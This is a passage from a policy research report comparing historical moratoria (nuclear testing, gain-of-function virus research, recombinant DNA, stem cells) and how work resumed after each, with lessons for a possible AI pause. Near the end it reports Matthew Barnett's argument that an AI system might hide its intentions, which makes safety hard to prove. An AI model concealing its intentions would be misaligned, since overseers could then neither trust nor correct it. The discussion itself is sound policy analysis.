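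Even this effort lapsed. From June 1960 until early 1961, the Nevada site had a budget for research on detecting explosions but none for preparing to test weapons, according to notes in the archive hosted by ICAAD. In January 1961 the AEC's General Alfred Starbird asked for whatever could be done within the budget. He wanted to be able to conduct about six of the most important tests at three to six months' notice.

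The Soviet Union prepared more thoroughly. In an assessment dated 7 September 1961, American intelligence estimated that Khrushchev had decided in late July to resume testing, but that workers had been preparing the test sites "for many months" in case he did. Menzies also inferred long preparation from the pace of the tests, with four explosions in the first six days. John Foster, a former director of the Livermore laboratory, drew the same conclusion in his foreword to Ogle's history.

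All of these are Western judgements, and two come from people with a case to make. But the Soviet Union could hardly have begun a large test series the day after announcing it without long preparation. Its intentions are less clear. Kennedy complained that it had prepared to test while negotiating, and Menzies called its part in the talks a sham. Yet a government that hoped for a treaty but doubted it would get one might also have prepared to test, which is why the Americans had dug their tunnels in Nevada.

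Some also suspected that the Soviet Union had never stopped testing. Teller said publicly that it had been testing underground throughout the moratorium. Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, saw no convincing evidence of this, and the director of the CIA told Kennedy that detecting a small test would be a matter of luck. Because Teller's claim was hard to prove or refute, the inability to check hurt the moratorium whether or not anyone had cheated.

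### The pressure to resume

In February 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, urged Kennedy to resume testing if the talks did not produce an agreement soon. They wanted tests in the atmosphere, while the Defense Department would have accepted underground ones. The State Department wanted to postpone the decision. In June Chet Holifield, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, asked the president to announce within weeks that testing would resume. A Gallup poll in July found that Americans favoured resuming by more than two to one, even if the United States did so alone.

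The poll suggests that public support for a halt may not last. People still feared fallout, and opinion abroad was still strongly against testing, but after nearly three years without an agreement, most Americans thought that restraint was helping the Soviet Union. This is only one poll, taken during a crisis over Berlin, so it may reflect the events of that summer more than how support for a halt changes over time.

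The military case for resuming tests was weaker than the pressure to do so suggested. Kennedy asked a panel under the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky to study the question. It found that there was no urgent need to test and that the United States would keep some technical lead for a while without testing. The panel left the decision to political and military judgement, and in early August Kennedy told his National Security Council, "We should clearly resume testing fairly soon". Opinion at the United Nations held him back, and he ordered preparations for tests that would take place no earlier than 1962.

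Khrushchev faced similar pressure. At the end of July he told John McCloy, Kennedy's disarmament adviser, that his scientists wanted to test a 100-megaton bomb and that the Berlin crisis had strengthened their case. He claimed that he was holding off the decision and had cheered the scientists up by predicting that the Americans would test first. He had probably already decided. The American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience* dates his decision to July, and the American assessment puts it late that month.

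At least one of those scientists disagreed. Andrei Sakharov, a designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, had published an article in 1958 estimating how many people fallout would harm. He also opposed the return to testing that the Soviet Union was planning that year. In a passage reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2023), he recalled warning that new tests might delay a ban for several years and cause hundreds of thousands of casualties, or even millions. He proposed waiting at least a year after Khrushchev's declaration and using the time to redesign the new weapons so that they could enter service untested, with calculation and small-scale experiments replacing many explosions.

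Sakharov later recounted that he objected again in July 1961, telling Khrushchev that new tests would mostly benefit the United States, and that Khrushchev overruled him. His proposals addressed the underlying problem: the military refused to accept any weapon without a test, so every month of the halt added to the list of weapons waiting for one.

### The collapse

The dispute over West Berlin, a Western outpost inside communist East Germany, probably determined the timing of the Soviet tests. Khrushchev was threatening to sign a treaty that would end the Western powers' rights there. According to the American assessment, the military reasons for testing had grown over time, and Western firmness over Berlin then added a political reason. Khrushchev had already tried an air show, a larger defence budget and a halt to troop cuts without much effect on the West, and a series of nuclear tests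 was a more forceful demonstration.

Soviet officials also said they resumed testing because the United States was ahead. It had carried out more than twice as many tests, and Tsarapkin later said that the Soviet Union could not let it keep the advantage. Bethe had recommended a halt to Eisenhower for much the same reason, since it would preserve the American lead. A halt that preserves one side's lead gives the other side a reason to end it, so the argument that persuaded Washington also helps explain the Soviet decision to resume testing.

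The Soviet news agency announced the Soviet Union's decision to resume testing at 7 p.m. Washington time (Office of the Historian, *Editorial Note*) on 30 August 1961, already 31 August in Moscow. Western negotiators at Geneva had finished presenting a last set of concessions that day, including one that would have let uncommitted countries supply half of each inspection team. The White House (1961) called the announcement "atomic blackmail". On 1 September American sensors picked up the first explosion.

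Kennedy and Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, responded on 3 September by offering an immediate ban on atmospheric tests, without inspections. The Soviet Union kept testing, and after the third explosion, on 5 September, Kennedy ordered underground tests to resume. He later said to his ambassador at the United Nations, "What choice did we have?"

Crews in Nevada were told to prepare on 1 September, according to a report in the archive hosted by ICAAD, and they fired their first shot two weeks later. Kennedy had wanted it to be bigger than the first Soviet test, which he had been told was 100 kilotons, but it was 2.6 kilotons. Atmospheric tests did not resume until the following April, partly because Kennedy hesitated and partly because the AEC had to rebuild what it had taken apart. In the foreword, Foster calls the return to testing "technically agonizing, operationally painful,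 and economically very costly".

The delay seems to have done little military damage. In December 1961 American and British experts agreed that the United States still had the overall advantage, though they thought it might lose that advantage in two or three years if it did not test in the atmosphere. But the American military had neglected its test sites during the moratorium, and it was determined not to do so during another halt.

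### The treaty of 1963

The three powers signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 5 August 1963. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Because it did not ban underground tests, there was no need for inspectors on Soviet soil. Each country could withdraw if events threatened its vital interests. The US Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, and it took effect on 10 October.

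Eisenhower had proposed something similar in April 1959, during the moratorium. Khrushchev rejected it within ten days because he wanted a ban on all tests, and he turned down further versions in 1961 and 1962. According to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the text he finally accepted was an American and British draft of August 1962 with two changes. The moratorium kept the talks going but did not produce this agreement. The preamble and 17 articles that negotiators agreed on during the halt belonged to a comprehensive treaty that nobody signed.

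The treaty was most effective against fallout, which was already a danger. The three powers never tested in the atmosphere again, but France and China refused to sign and together carried out more than 70 atmospheric tests, the last by China in 1980. The treaty did nothing about the hydrogen bombs already stockpiled.

The treaty also did little to stop weapons from improving, which was the only danger for which the moratorium had come early. Underground testing became routine, and American officials began preparing for larger underground tests in the month the treaty was signed. The Joint Chiefs had supported the treaty only on condition that the test programme continued. The government also promised to stay ready to test in the atmosphere, and the AEC later commissioned Ogle's history as background reading for the people who might have to run those tests.

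### The American halt since 1992

The United States last exploded a nuclear weapon in 1992, and by the autumn of 2026 its current halt had lasted about twelve times as long as the first one. The main difference is that its laboratories have learned to maintain weapons without testing them, much as Sakharov had proposed. They use computer simulation and "subcritical" experiments, which TAG24's *US says ready to hold low-yield nuclear tests amid explosive China charges* describes as safety checks that stop short of a nuclear chain reaction. A 1996 treaty banning all nuclear explosions has never come into force. In October 2025 President Trump ordered testing to resume, and specialists told Losey (2025), in *Experts*, that other countries would follow and use the chance to catch up. In February 2026 a State Department official said that the United States would test on an "equal basis" with China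 and Russia, which it accuses of secret low-yield tests (Tandon, in *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests* (2026)). Both countries deny it. In March another official told senators that the government had not decided what a test programme would look like, according to Newsmax's *State Dept* (2026). The halt appeared to be holding at the start of October 2026. On 30 September the NNSA (2026), the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, had set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, reports that the aim was to improve detection of muffled nuclear tests, the method of cheating that Latter had worked out in 1959.

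## Counts of the work done before and after each moratorium

Nuclear explosions above ground are hard to hide, and people have counted tests by year and country, so the test moratorium is the best of the three for measuring how fast halted work resumes. For virus research, the most useful records are those of individual projects. For recombinant DNA, most of the evidence is the dates when laboratories reached particular milestones.

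### Nuclear tests from 1955 to 1964

The table gives yearly figures from the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*. The halt ran from early November 1958 to the end of August 1961.

| Country | 1955 | 1956 | 1957 | 1958 | 1959 | 1960 | 1961 | 1962 | 1963 | 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 6 | 9 | 16 | 34 | 0 | 0 | 59 | 79 | 0 | 9 |
| United States | 18 | 18 | 32 | 77 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 96 | 47 | 45 |
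| United Kingdom | 0 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| France | – | – | – | – | – | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| China | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | 1 |
| All countries | 24 | 33 | 55 | 116 | 0 | 3 | 71 | 178 | 50 | 60 |

The Soviet Union carried out all 59 of its 1961 tests in the last four months of the year, averaging almost as many a month as in the whole of 1957. It carried out another 79 in 1962, for a total of 138 tests in 16 months, compared with 83 in the nine years between its first bomb and the halt. The JFK Library's lower figure of 31 tests covers only three months, but that can hardly explain the whole difference from the 59 listed for 1961. Later lists may include small explosions that outsiders missed at the time.

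The United States took longer to increase its testing. It carried out ten tests in the last three and a half months of 1961, roughly its 1957 pace, and its surge came the following year. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015) dates Operation Dominic, a large Pacific series, to April through November 1962.

Some of the American increase was permanent. Before the halt, the United States tested in separate series with gaps between them. From September 1961 it tested in Nevada all year round. It carried out 47 tests in 1963 and 45 in 1964, compared with 32 in 1957. If the increase had come only from postponed tests, it would have disappeared once those tests were done.

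Other tallies differ slightly. The Department of Energy lists 1,026 American tests and 28 joint tests with Britain. The Arms Control Association's American total is 1,030, apparently because it includes four tests from 1963 that the department lists as joint. *United States Nuclear Tests* (Norris and Cochran, 1994) gives 1,051, and the Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945* gives 1,032. These differences hardly matter here, because the department's American figures for 1955–62 match those in the table.

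### How much testing the powers made up

Measuring catch-up requires an assumption about how many tests the powers would have carried out in a normal year. Then

share made up = (tests after the halt − normal tests for the same period) ÷ tests missed during the halt

If testing had continued at the 1957 rate of 55 a year, the three powers would have carried out about 156 tests during the 34-month halt and another 73 in the 16 months from September 1961 to December 1962. They actually carried out 246 in those 16 months. The 173 extra tests made up for 111 percent of those missed during the halt. Measured against the 1958 rate instead, they missed about 329 tests and made up for only 91 of them, or 28 percent.

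The same calculation for each country gives very different results.

| | Tests missed at the 1957 rate | Share made up | Tests missed at the 1958 rate | Share made up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 45 | 257% | 96 | 96% |
| United States | 91 | 70% | 218 | 2% |
| United Kingdom | 20 | None | 14 | None |

The Soviet Union made up nearly all the tests it missed during the moratorium, or more than all of them, whichever year is taken as normal. Britain made up none. The share of missed tests that the United States made up depends almost entirely on which year is chosen.

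The differences fit what each country had done during the halt. The Soviet Union had spent months preparing to test, while the United States had let its Pacific site run down. Britain carried out all its tests from 1962 onwards jointly with the United States in Nevada, according to the Acronym Institute, so it no longer had a separate test programme that could catch up. All three countries stopped at about the same time and for about as long, but only the Soviet Union clearly came back in a rush, so the length of a halt is evidently a poor guide to how much work will follow it.

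### The rush before the halt

The year 1958 is a poor baseline because the powers rushed to test before the halt began. Eisenhower's offer in August gave everyone at least two months' notice. The three powers carried out 116 tests that year, more than twice as many as in 1957, even though they stopped in early November. The rush explains only part of the increase, because the United States was already about to start a series in the spring, before it offered to stop. Britain's total fell from seven to five.

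The halt did not prevent the tests that governments brought forward to October 1958. Using 1958 as the baseline treats those tests as if the powers would have repeated them every year, so it overstates the testing lost to the halt and understates the catch-up afterward.

The 1957 rate could be too low, because testing was growing quickly and the three powers had carried out only 24 tests in 1955. But after the surge, from 1963 to 1969, they averaged about 60 tests a year, close to the 1957 figure. If the missed tests are estimated at that rate, the three powers had made up about 98 percent of them by the end of 1962. The later average makes 1957 look much more typical than 1958, although it is not an independent measure of what would have happened without the halt, since the 1963 treaty had forced them to test underground.

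It may be fairer to count the rush before the halt and the surge after it together. From 1958 to 1962, the three powers carried out 362 tests, or about 72 a year. At the 1957 rate, they would have carried out 275. The halt reduced the total only if they would otherwise have averaged more than 72 tests a year. They would have passed that rate easily if testing had kept growing as it did from 1955 to 1957. If testing had levelled off at 60 a year, they would have carried out 300 tests, fewer than they did with the moratorium.

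The moratorium still gave people who wanted less fallout nearly three years without it from these countries. But because of the surge, counting only the quiet years, or only from the day the moratorium began, would greatly exaggerate what it achieved.

### Other reasons for the surge

The Berlin crisis may account for some of the tests in 1961 and 1962. The Soviet Union tested fastest at the start, with about 15 tests a month in late 1961 and six to seven a month in 1962. A backlog from the moratorium would produce this pattern, but so would a crisis that was at its worst when testing resumed.

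France was one of the Western powers with rights in Berlin, but it had not joined the halt and so had no backlog of tests. It conducted three tests in 1960, two in 1961 and one in 1962. If the Berlin crisis alone made governments test more, one might have expected France to test more too. But France was new to testing and had few bombs to test, so this is only slight evidence that the halt itself contributed to the surge elsewhere.

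The prospect of another halt may also have raised the 1962 figures. By August of that year, the United States and Britain had proposed a treaty banning atmospheric tests, which gave all sides a reason to finish such tests while they could. The Soviet Union carried out no tests in 1963. If so, some of the 1962 testing that looks like catch-up after the first halt was done in anticipation of another.

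Plowshare, an American programme to use nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, shows more directly how work can be postponed until a halt ends. The United States announced it in June 1958. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, the moratorium prevented any Plowshare nuclear explosions until December 1961, but the programme continued planning and experimenting with ordinary explosives. Its first nuclear test came less than three months after American testing resumed. It carried out 27 tests between late 1961 and mid-1973, a little over two a year. The programme was ready to start quickly, but three years of preparation did not lead to a long run of rapid testing.

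### The virus projects that waited

The funding pause for gain-of-function research affected 21 studies. There are no yearly counts of this work, and they would mean little with so few studies. Following individual projects is more informative.

The earlier voluntary halt had shown that virologists could return to this work quickly. Epstein (2025) writes in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that they first agreed to stop for 60 days, then extended the halt for almost eight months, when three leading influenza researchers called for it to end. In 2013, the year the halt ended, scientific reviewers judged worth funding two projects that the government would later put on hold. By October 2014, Kawaoka had government approval for further studies of how H5N1 spreads. He told NPR (2014) that he would now have to pause them, and that he did not know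 what else critics wanted after the new rules that followed the voluntary halt.

*NIH Resumes MERS, Flu Studies* (Root, 2014) reported that by late December 2014, about two months into the pause, NIH had let some MERS and influenza studies resume. NIH's exemptions left at most 11 of the 21 studies to restart when the pause ended.

Kawaoka's plans in December 2017 are the clearest example of pent-up work. During the pause, his group had been identifying mutations that help bird flu viruses copy themselves in mammalian cells, without using live virus. He told CIDRAP that his group would now propose testing how those mutations affected the virus itself. Permitted research had kept producing ideas for experiments that the pause ruled out, much as the overhang theory predicts. Scientific American reported that Fouchier also had proposals ready and hoped to resubmit studies of the H5 and H7 strains.

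But researchers still had to get through the new P3CO review. The table shows what happened to all four projects that reached it, according to *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, a page from the health department's preparedness office (ASPR).

| Project | Referred for review | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| How H7N9 viruses could come to spread through the air | 2018 | Approved with changes, funds released in 2019 |
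| How bird flu viruses spread among mammals | 2018 | Approved with changes, funds released in 2019, support ended in August 2020 |
| A network of influenza research centres | 2019 | Enhanced-pathogen part refused, the rest funded until March 2021 |
| Mainly enhanced-pathogen work, details not public | 2024 | Refused, no part funded |

Both projects referred in 2018 had passed scientific review in 2013, before the funding pause. NIH had let their laboratories spend the money on other research in the meantime. The reviewers found no safer method that would answer the same questions as well, and they asked for changes to increase the benefits and reduce the risks. By February 2019 the experiments had been on hold for more than four years, according to KFF's *Controversial experiments that could make bird flu more risky poised to resume*, which summarizes a report in *Science*. In March the Wisconsin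 laboratory was about to restart, according to *Why The Scientific Debate Over A UW Bird Flu Study Isn't Going* (Cushman, 2019). These researchers had to wait more than a year after the pause ended.

The counts show very little sign of a rush of work after the gain-of-function pause. Between the end of the pause and 2024, the enhanced-pathogen work in two projects passed review, and both projects had begun before the pause. Up to nine other waiting studies might have restarted without review, but even if all of them did, the total would be 11 restarts, fewer than the 21 studies the pause had affected.

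### Why the work did not come back in a rush

The most likely reason is that permission came slowly and one project at a time. The scientists were ready with a backlog of experiments, but the review controlled how quickly they could start them. The Soviet government, by contrast, both ended the halt and ran the tests, and it had already decided to carry them out.

Researchers may also have lost interest or moved on. In a report carried by the NZ Herald, nearly two dozen virologists described a retreat from sensitive experiments across their profession. Some had stopped proposing them because plans were stuck in long, opaque government reviews. But these accounts come from people whose work the reviews affected, and some spoke anonymously. They also described a political climate that had become much more hostile to virus research, so the funding pause can explain only part of the retreat.

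There is better evidence that interruptions to funding can drive researchers away. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (2024) links employment records to scientific papers to track people in laboratories that depended on a single R01, NIH's standard research grant. When funding was interrupted, some of them left American employment. Of those the interruptions pushed out, 87 percent were also publishing less, so most had not simply taken their research to another country. The study emphasizes the effect on graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, whose training is costly to replace.

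This would make it harder to catch up after a pause in which laboratories lost their staff. The gain-of-function pause probably did less damage of this kind, because NIH redirected money to other work in at least two of the affected projects. A laboratory could drop an experiment and still keep its staff. The effect is more likely to matter when a halt cuts off a field's income as well as forbidding some of its work.

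### Whether virus research moved abroad

A smaller American effort would matter little if other countries or private funders had taken over the experiments. Fouchier relied on American money even in the Netherlands, which suggests that it was not easy to replace. But his case cannot show what happened in dozens of less prominent laboratories.

The broadest count of papers comes from Schuerger, Batalis and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Global Gain-of-Function Research Landscape*. They trained a computer program to search a database of biomedical papers for experiments that made pathogens more or less dangerous, and specialists then checked a sample of 488 papers. The team estimated that scientists published about 7,000 such papers between 2000 and mid-2022. Researchers at American institutions contributed to about 53 percent of them, and researchers at Chinese institutions to about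 21 percent.

Those shares are for the whole period, so we can't tell from them whether the American share fell after 2014. The count also includes much work that the pause did not cover, such as research on bacteria and fungi, and nearly twice as many studies weakened a pathogen as strengthened one. Only about 2 percent of the papers involved infecting ferrets, which is ten papers in the sample that specialists checked, or roughly 140 overall in more than 22 years. Even a large change in the number of experiments like those that caused the controversy could therefore go unnoticed in the total.

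International collaboration could also hide displaced work. Chinese institutions were the most common foreign partners on American papers, and Schuerger and colleagues counted a joint paper once for each country. The American share would therefore stay the same if an American laboratory left the riskiest experiment to its Chinese partner. The database also leaves out papers in other languages and research that companies keep secret, and displaced work might end up in either.

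About 42 percent of the papers that only strengthened a pathogen used serial passage, in which researchers pass a pathogen repeatedly through cells or animals and let it evolve. This method needs little equipment, so other laboratories could have taken up some of the work. That is a reason to check whether the work moved, but it doesn't show that it did. A useful count would cover influenza, SARS and MERS separately, give yearly totals by country and funder, and exclude experiments that the pause allowed. No such count appears to be available.

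Even a good count of papers could mislead if it ignores funding. *Pathogen Security* describes a study in which Dias and colleagues examined research on anthrax and Ebola after the United States tightened its security rules. They found that the number of papers published each year rose markedly, but so did funding, and researchers produced far fewer papers per million dollars.

| Pathogen | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 |
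|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, which the rules did not cover | 26 | 17 |

Productivity by this measure also fell for the unregulated bacterium, so the rules were not the only cause, but it fell much further for anthrax. Someone who counted only papers would have concluded that research was flourishing and missed how much more expensive it had become.

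### The first products of recombinant DNA

A yearly count of funded projects or published papers for 1973–80 would allow a similar calculation for recombinant DNA. The histories discussed earlier mostly trace particular experiments and people, so dated milestones have to stand in for a count. These milestones can show whether the field as a whole stalled, but not how many postponed experiments scientists carried out in any year.

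The field did not stall for long. Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976, about a year after Asilomar and the same year NIH issued its guidelines. In 1977 Genentech and its academic partners got *E. coli* to make somatostatin, a human hormone. In 1978 they did the same with human insulin, which entered clinical trials in 1980. Bacteria produced their first human hormone only about four years after joined plasmids were first copied in *E. coli*, even though the moratorium and the wait for guidelines took up nearly half of that time.

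The moratorium had not covered experiments like the insulin work, so this growth may not have been catch-up. Commercial interest could speed up the permitted research even if no one was waiting to do the paused experiments. Lobban's idea of making human hormones in bacteria was also several years old by then.

The rules may have influenced which methods companies chose. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* notes that Genentech cloned an artificial insulin gene, one that chemists had built rather than copied from human cells. Asilomar had recommended stricter precautions for DNA from mammals, so an artificial gene was probably easier to work with under the guidelines. The university laboratory that had used an uncertified plasmid in the same race did not have this advantage.

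The experiments that biologists had deferred returned more slowly. Many needed weakened bacteria that nobody had finished developing by 1975, and the most dangerous permitted ones needed a P4 laboratory. In June 1978 NIH was inviting applications to use a certified P4 laboratory of limited size at Frederick, Maryland. Researchers who had to apply for space there could hardly carry out a burst of high-risk experiments after their four-year wait.

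Some of the people best prepared to do the work had also moved to other research. By June 1971 Janet Mertz had shown that she could put a purified plasmid back into *E. coli*, a central step in the tumour-virus experiment. After her doctorate she went to England, and by the end of the moratorium she was working on other methods for studying tumour viruses, partly because of her concerns about genetic engineering. Her career alone cannot show what happened across the field.

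### Volume, capability and the missing comparison

In a count of tests, a safety experiment adds as much to the total as the test of a new hydrogen bomb. The Department of Energy's list includes underground explosions with little or no nuclear yield, and it separates tests of new weapons from safety experiments and tests of what explosions do to military equipment. The United States also tested at high altitude in the Pacific in 1962 to study the effects of explosions there, rather than to make up for missed work on warheads. The powers could therefore have caught up completely in the number of tests while remaining behind in some designs, or learned the most important things they had missed from the first few explosions.

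The same problem is worse for virus research, where a single experiment can matter more than all the others. Two studies of H5N1 in ferrets started the controversy. If one of the two projects that resumed in 2019 had produced a virus able to start a pandemic, the small number of projects would not have reduced the harm. Fewer experiments do make an accident less likely if they are all equally dangerous, but reviewers would need to know how dangerous each one was to say by how much.

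Capability can also grow while the count is zero. Weapons designers kept working throughout the test moratorium, and some virologists studied mutations without live virus during theirs. The historical cases support this part of the overhang theory best, since people did prepare for the work they could not do. The later counts differ mainly because governments and reviewers let people do that work all at once in some cases but not in others.

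Nobody can observe what would have happened after 1958, 1974 or 2014 without a moratorium. Comparisons with places that did not stop can narrow the uncertainty, but France was too new to nuclear testing to be a good match for the Soviet Union, and every US government agency was subject to the 2014 funding pause. Research on NIH funding gaps can compare laboratories that lose their funding with similar ones that keep theirs at the same time, but a moratorium that stops a whole field leaves no unaffected laboratories for comparison.

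## Studies that compare moratoria with one another and with AI

Jeffrey Heninger's search for overhang examined what happened to a technology after a halt, while Herzog and Parson examined the purpose of each of twelve halts. They wanted to advise on climate engineering, the deliberate changing of the climate on a large scale, for example by spraying reflective droplets into the upper atmosphere. Seven of their cases come from diplomacy, including the moratoria on commercial whaling and on mining in Antarctica, and five from biology.

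### Three purposes for a moratorium

A risk-management moratorium gives people time to assess a danger and work out how to control it. A bargaining moratorium stops acts that could wreck a negotiation, such as seizing a resource while governments are discussing who owns it. A principled-conflict moratorium is a partial victory for people who think an activity is wrong whatever its risks and would have preferred a ban. Some moratoria are of more than one type. For example, supporters of the whaling moratorium included people who feared that whales would die out and people who objected to killing them at all.

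| Type | When a halt is useful | What it should cover | What should end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | When risky work is growing faster than people can assess or control it | The dangerous work, but not the research needed to understand it | Enough progress in assessing and controlling the risk |
| Bargaining | When one side could gain by acting alone and so spoil the talks | Provocative acts, including fairly safe ones | The agreement that the parties want |
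| Principled conflict | When opponents can win a halt but not a ban | As much as opponents can persuade others to accept | Disputed, because opponents do not want it to end |

Herzog and Parson class the recombinant DNA and virus halts as risk management and the nuclear-test halt as bargaining, so their outcomes should be judged differently. A risk-management halt succeeds if people can control the danger better when it ends. A bargaining halt that ends without an agreement has failed at its main purpose, even if people learned a lot during it.

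They judge the recombinant DNA moratorium highly effective, partly because the rules that followed were strict enough for NIH to relax them later without accidents. That judgment is fair to the safety rules but generous about the risk assessment, since the biologists at Asilomar were still largely guessing. They judge the virologists' 2012 halt more harshly. In their view, the researchers treated public fear as the main problem and used the time to explain themselves, which left outsiders more worried than before. The federal funding pause was still in force when they wrote. It produced a long risk assessment and a new review, but it did not meet their other requirement, that people trust the decision that follows a halt.

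Herzog and Parson credit nuclear test moratoria with helping to bring about the 1963 treaty, by signalling cooperation and showing that stopping was practical. The first halt only weakly supports this claim, because Khrushchev rejected a partial ban while the halt was in force and accepted one two years after it had collapsed. Herzog and Parson also argue that for a bargaining halt to succeed, it must be fair enough that every party wants to comply and last long enough for the parties to reach agreement. These conditions better explain the collapse, because the halt preserved an American lead and the American promise expired after 14 months, before the talks had finished.

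A less famous case met both conditions. In 1997 the United States said it would not lease tracts for oil drilling in a deep part of the Gulf of Mexico until it reached an agreement with Mexico. Mexico's state oil company could not drill at such depths, and Mexicans feared that American companies would drain shared reservoirs from the American side. A treaty in 2000 halted drilling close to the new boundary for ten years, and the two countries later extended the halt to 2014. It ended after a second treaty settled how they would develop the shared reservoirs. The stronger side gave up an advantage, which reassured the weaker one. An AI pause that froze one country's lead over another would be closer to the nuclear case.

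For a risk-management halt to work, people must be able to study the danger while the dangerous work is on hold. Herzog and Parson think this was easy for DNA and viruses, because the main fear was a laboratory escape and biologists could improve containment without doing the risky experiments. They think it is much harder for climate engineering, where a small experiment only partly shows what a large one would do. They therefore want a halt that people review and adjust as they learn, with a first term of perhaps ten years. It might ban experiments above one limit and allow research below a second, much lower limit, leaving the rules for experiments between the two for later.

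AI is more like climate engineering in this respect if safety researchers learn most from systems close to the ones they fear, as supporters of a late pause believe. An early pause that can end only when people understand the danger might then never end. *We're Not Ready* proposes a series of stops, which avoids this problem because developers would learn from each step.

### Halts that began well before the danger

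Katja Grace found almost no planning for distant dangers at Asilomar, but some of the other halts in Herzog and Parson's study began early. Ten days after scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, President Clinton barred federal money for cloning humans, which nobody could yet do. He also asked privately funded researchers to hold off, and the biotechnology industry's association agreed at once. Herzog and Parson think the voluntary halts calmed the public and helped prevent a broader law that would have stopped useful research on cells.

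The halt to mining in Antarctica was also early. The countries that govern the continent agreed to it in the 1970s, when companies were interested in the minerals but unwilling to invest without legal rules. In 1991 the governments renewed it for 50 years. It has held, but it has not yet been severely tested, because no company has had to close a mine. Herzog and Parson doubt that a stricter halt would survive the discovery of a very valuable deposit.

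So early halts can last, at least where few people have much to lose. But Herzog and Parson also expect a halt to a new activity to be less stable than a halt to an old one, because the activity keeps changing as the science advances. Lawmakers who restricted cloning often described a particular technique, and researchers then developed others the laws did not cover. A cap on training compute would have the same weakness if better software let developers reach a dangerous capability with less compute. A broader cap would last longer but would also stop more harmless work.

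Designers of an AI pause could borrow the exit procedure in the Antarctic agreement. A country that wants to mine must first propose new rules. If the rules have not come into force within three years, the country may withdraw from the agreement, and it may start mining two years after that. Other governments would therefore have about five years to respond. They had about a day in 1961, when the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing.

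### Short halts and lasting bans

In his 2023 essay *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett divides moratoria into those that are quickly lifted and those that become lasting bans. He puts the recombinant DNA moratorium and the 2014 gain-of-function pause in the first group. The second includes the 1958 nuclear moratorium and halts to human cloning. He describes the 1958 moratorium as a halt to above-ground tests and says the 1963 treaty made it law.

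The nuclear moratorium as a whole belongs with the temporary ones, contrary to Barnett's description. It collapsed in 1961, and it had covered underground tests, which the treaty later allowed. Barnett is right that the three powers have always kept to the treaty's ban on atmospheric tests.

The gain-of-function pause is also hard to classify. It lasted 38 months, four months longer than the nuclear moratorium, so "quickly lifted" did not fit it well even in 2023. Since then the US government has halted funding again and issued a policy that bans funding for the most dangerous experiments. Both cases could now go in either group, depending on the year and the experiments considered.

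Barnett's underlying worry is that a temporary AI pause would become permanent. He estimates a 10 to 50 percent chance that open-ended legal restrictions will hold back advanced AI for more than ten years. One of his examples is Germany's halt to nuclear power after the 2011 Fukushima accident. The government meant the halt to last three months, but it became part of a complete phase-out. Barnett also thinks nobody knows how to prove an AI system safe, since it might hide its intentions, and that a growing overhang would make governments reluctant to end a pause.

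Two cases in Herzog and Parson's study support him. Since the mid-1990s, a clause in the US budget has barred federal money for research that destroys human embryos. Congress must renew the clause each year, and by 2016 it had always done so. The whaling moratorium was due for review after a 1990 scientific report. The scientists reported that hunters could safely take some whales under quotas, but opponents then insisted on new procedures for enforcing the quotas, and the moratorium continued.

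In both cases many supporters objected to the activity on principle, so no finding about risk could satisfy them. The recombinant DNA moratorium ended on time, and its supporters were worried about safety and wanted to get back to work. The length of an AI pause would therefore depend partly on who had campaigned for it. Barnett expects some people to want to keep it for reasons other than safety, such as protecting their jobs, and a safety test would give these people no reason to let it end.

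Countries can get around a moratorium while it remains in force. Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993, which its formal objection to the moratorium allowed, and Japan killed thousands of whales under an exception for research. Barnett expects the temptation to evade a pause to be far greater with AI, because a country that broke one might become enormously rich.

### American stem-cell research after 2001

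Case histories rarely show how much work a restriction prevents. The best measurement among these comparisons comes from research on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell. In August 2001, President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for this research to cell lines that already existed. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) estimates how the restriction affected American research.

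They used records of papers and citations in a difference-in-differences design, according to the abstract of *Growing Stem Cells*. Such a design compares how a restricted group changed after a policy with how a similar, unrestricted group changed over the same period. In its simplest proportional form,

shortfall = 1 − (growth of the restricted research ÷ growth of the comparison research)

If the comparison research doubled while the restricted research grew by a quarter, the shortfall would be 1 − 1.25/2, or 37.5 percent. Someone who looked only at the rising number of papers from the restricted research would conclude that the policy had done no harm.

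The actual shortfall was about that size. ITIF (2012), a technology policy think tank, reports that American output was 35 to 40 percent below what the researchers would have expected without the policy. ITIF calls the policy a ban on federal funding, but an earlier version of the study by Furman and colleagues notes that it also allowed the first federal funding for this research. The estimate therefore reflects a restriction that came with some new money, and a complete halt might have had a larger effect. The earlier version also says that nobody had anticipated the form of the policy. Scientists thus had little chance to rush their work through beforehand, as the nuclear powers did with their tests in 1958.

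The restriction affected some scientists and some kinds of research more than others. Furman and colleagues found that scientists at elite American institutions, and Americans with partners abroad, drove the research after 2003. They probably found it easiest to get other funding or to use cell lines elsewhere. Herzog and Parson add that early-stage work suffered most, because it was too far from any product to attract private investors.

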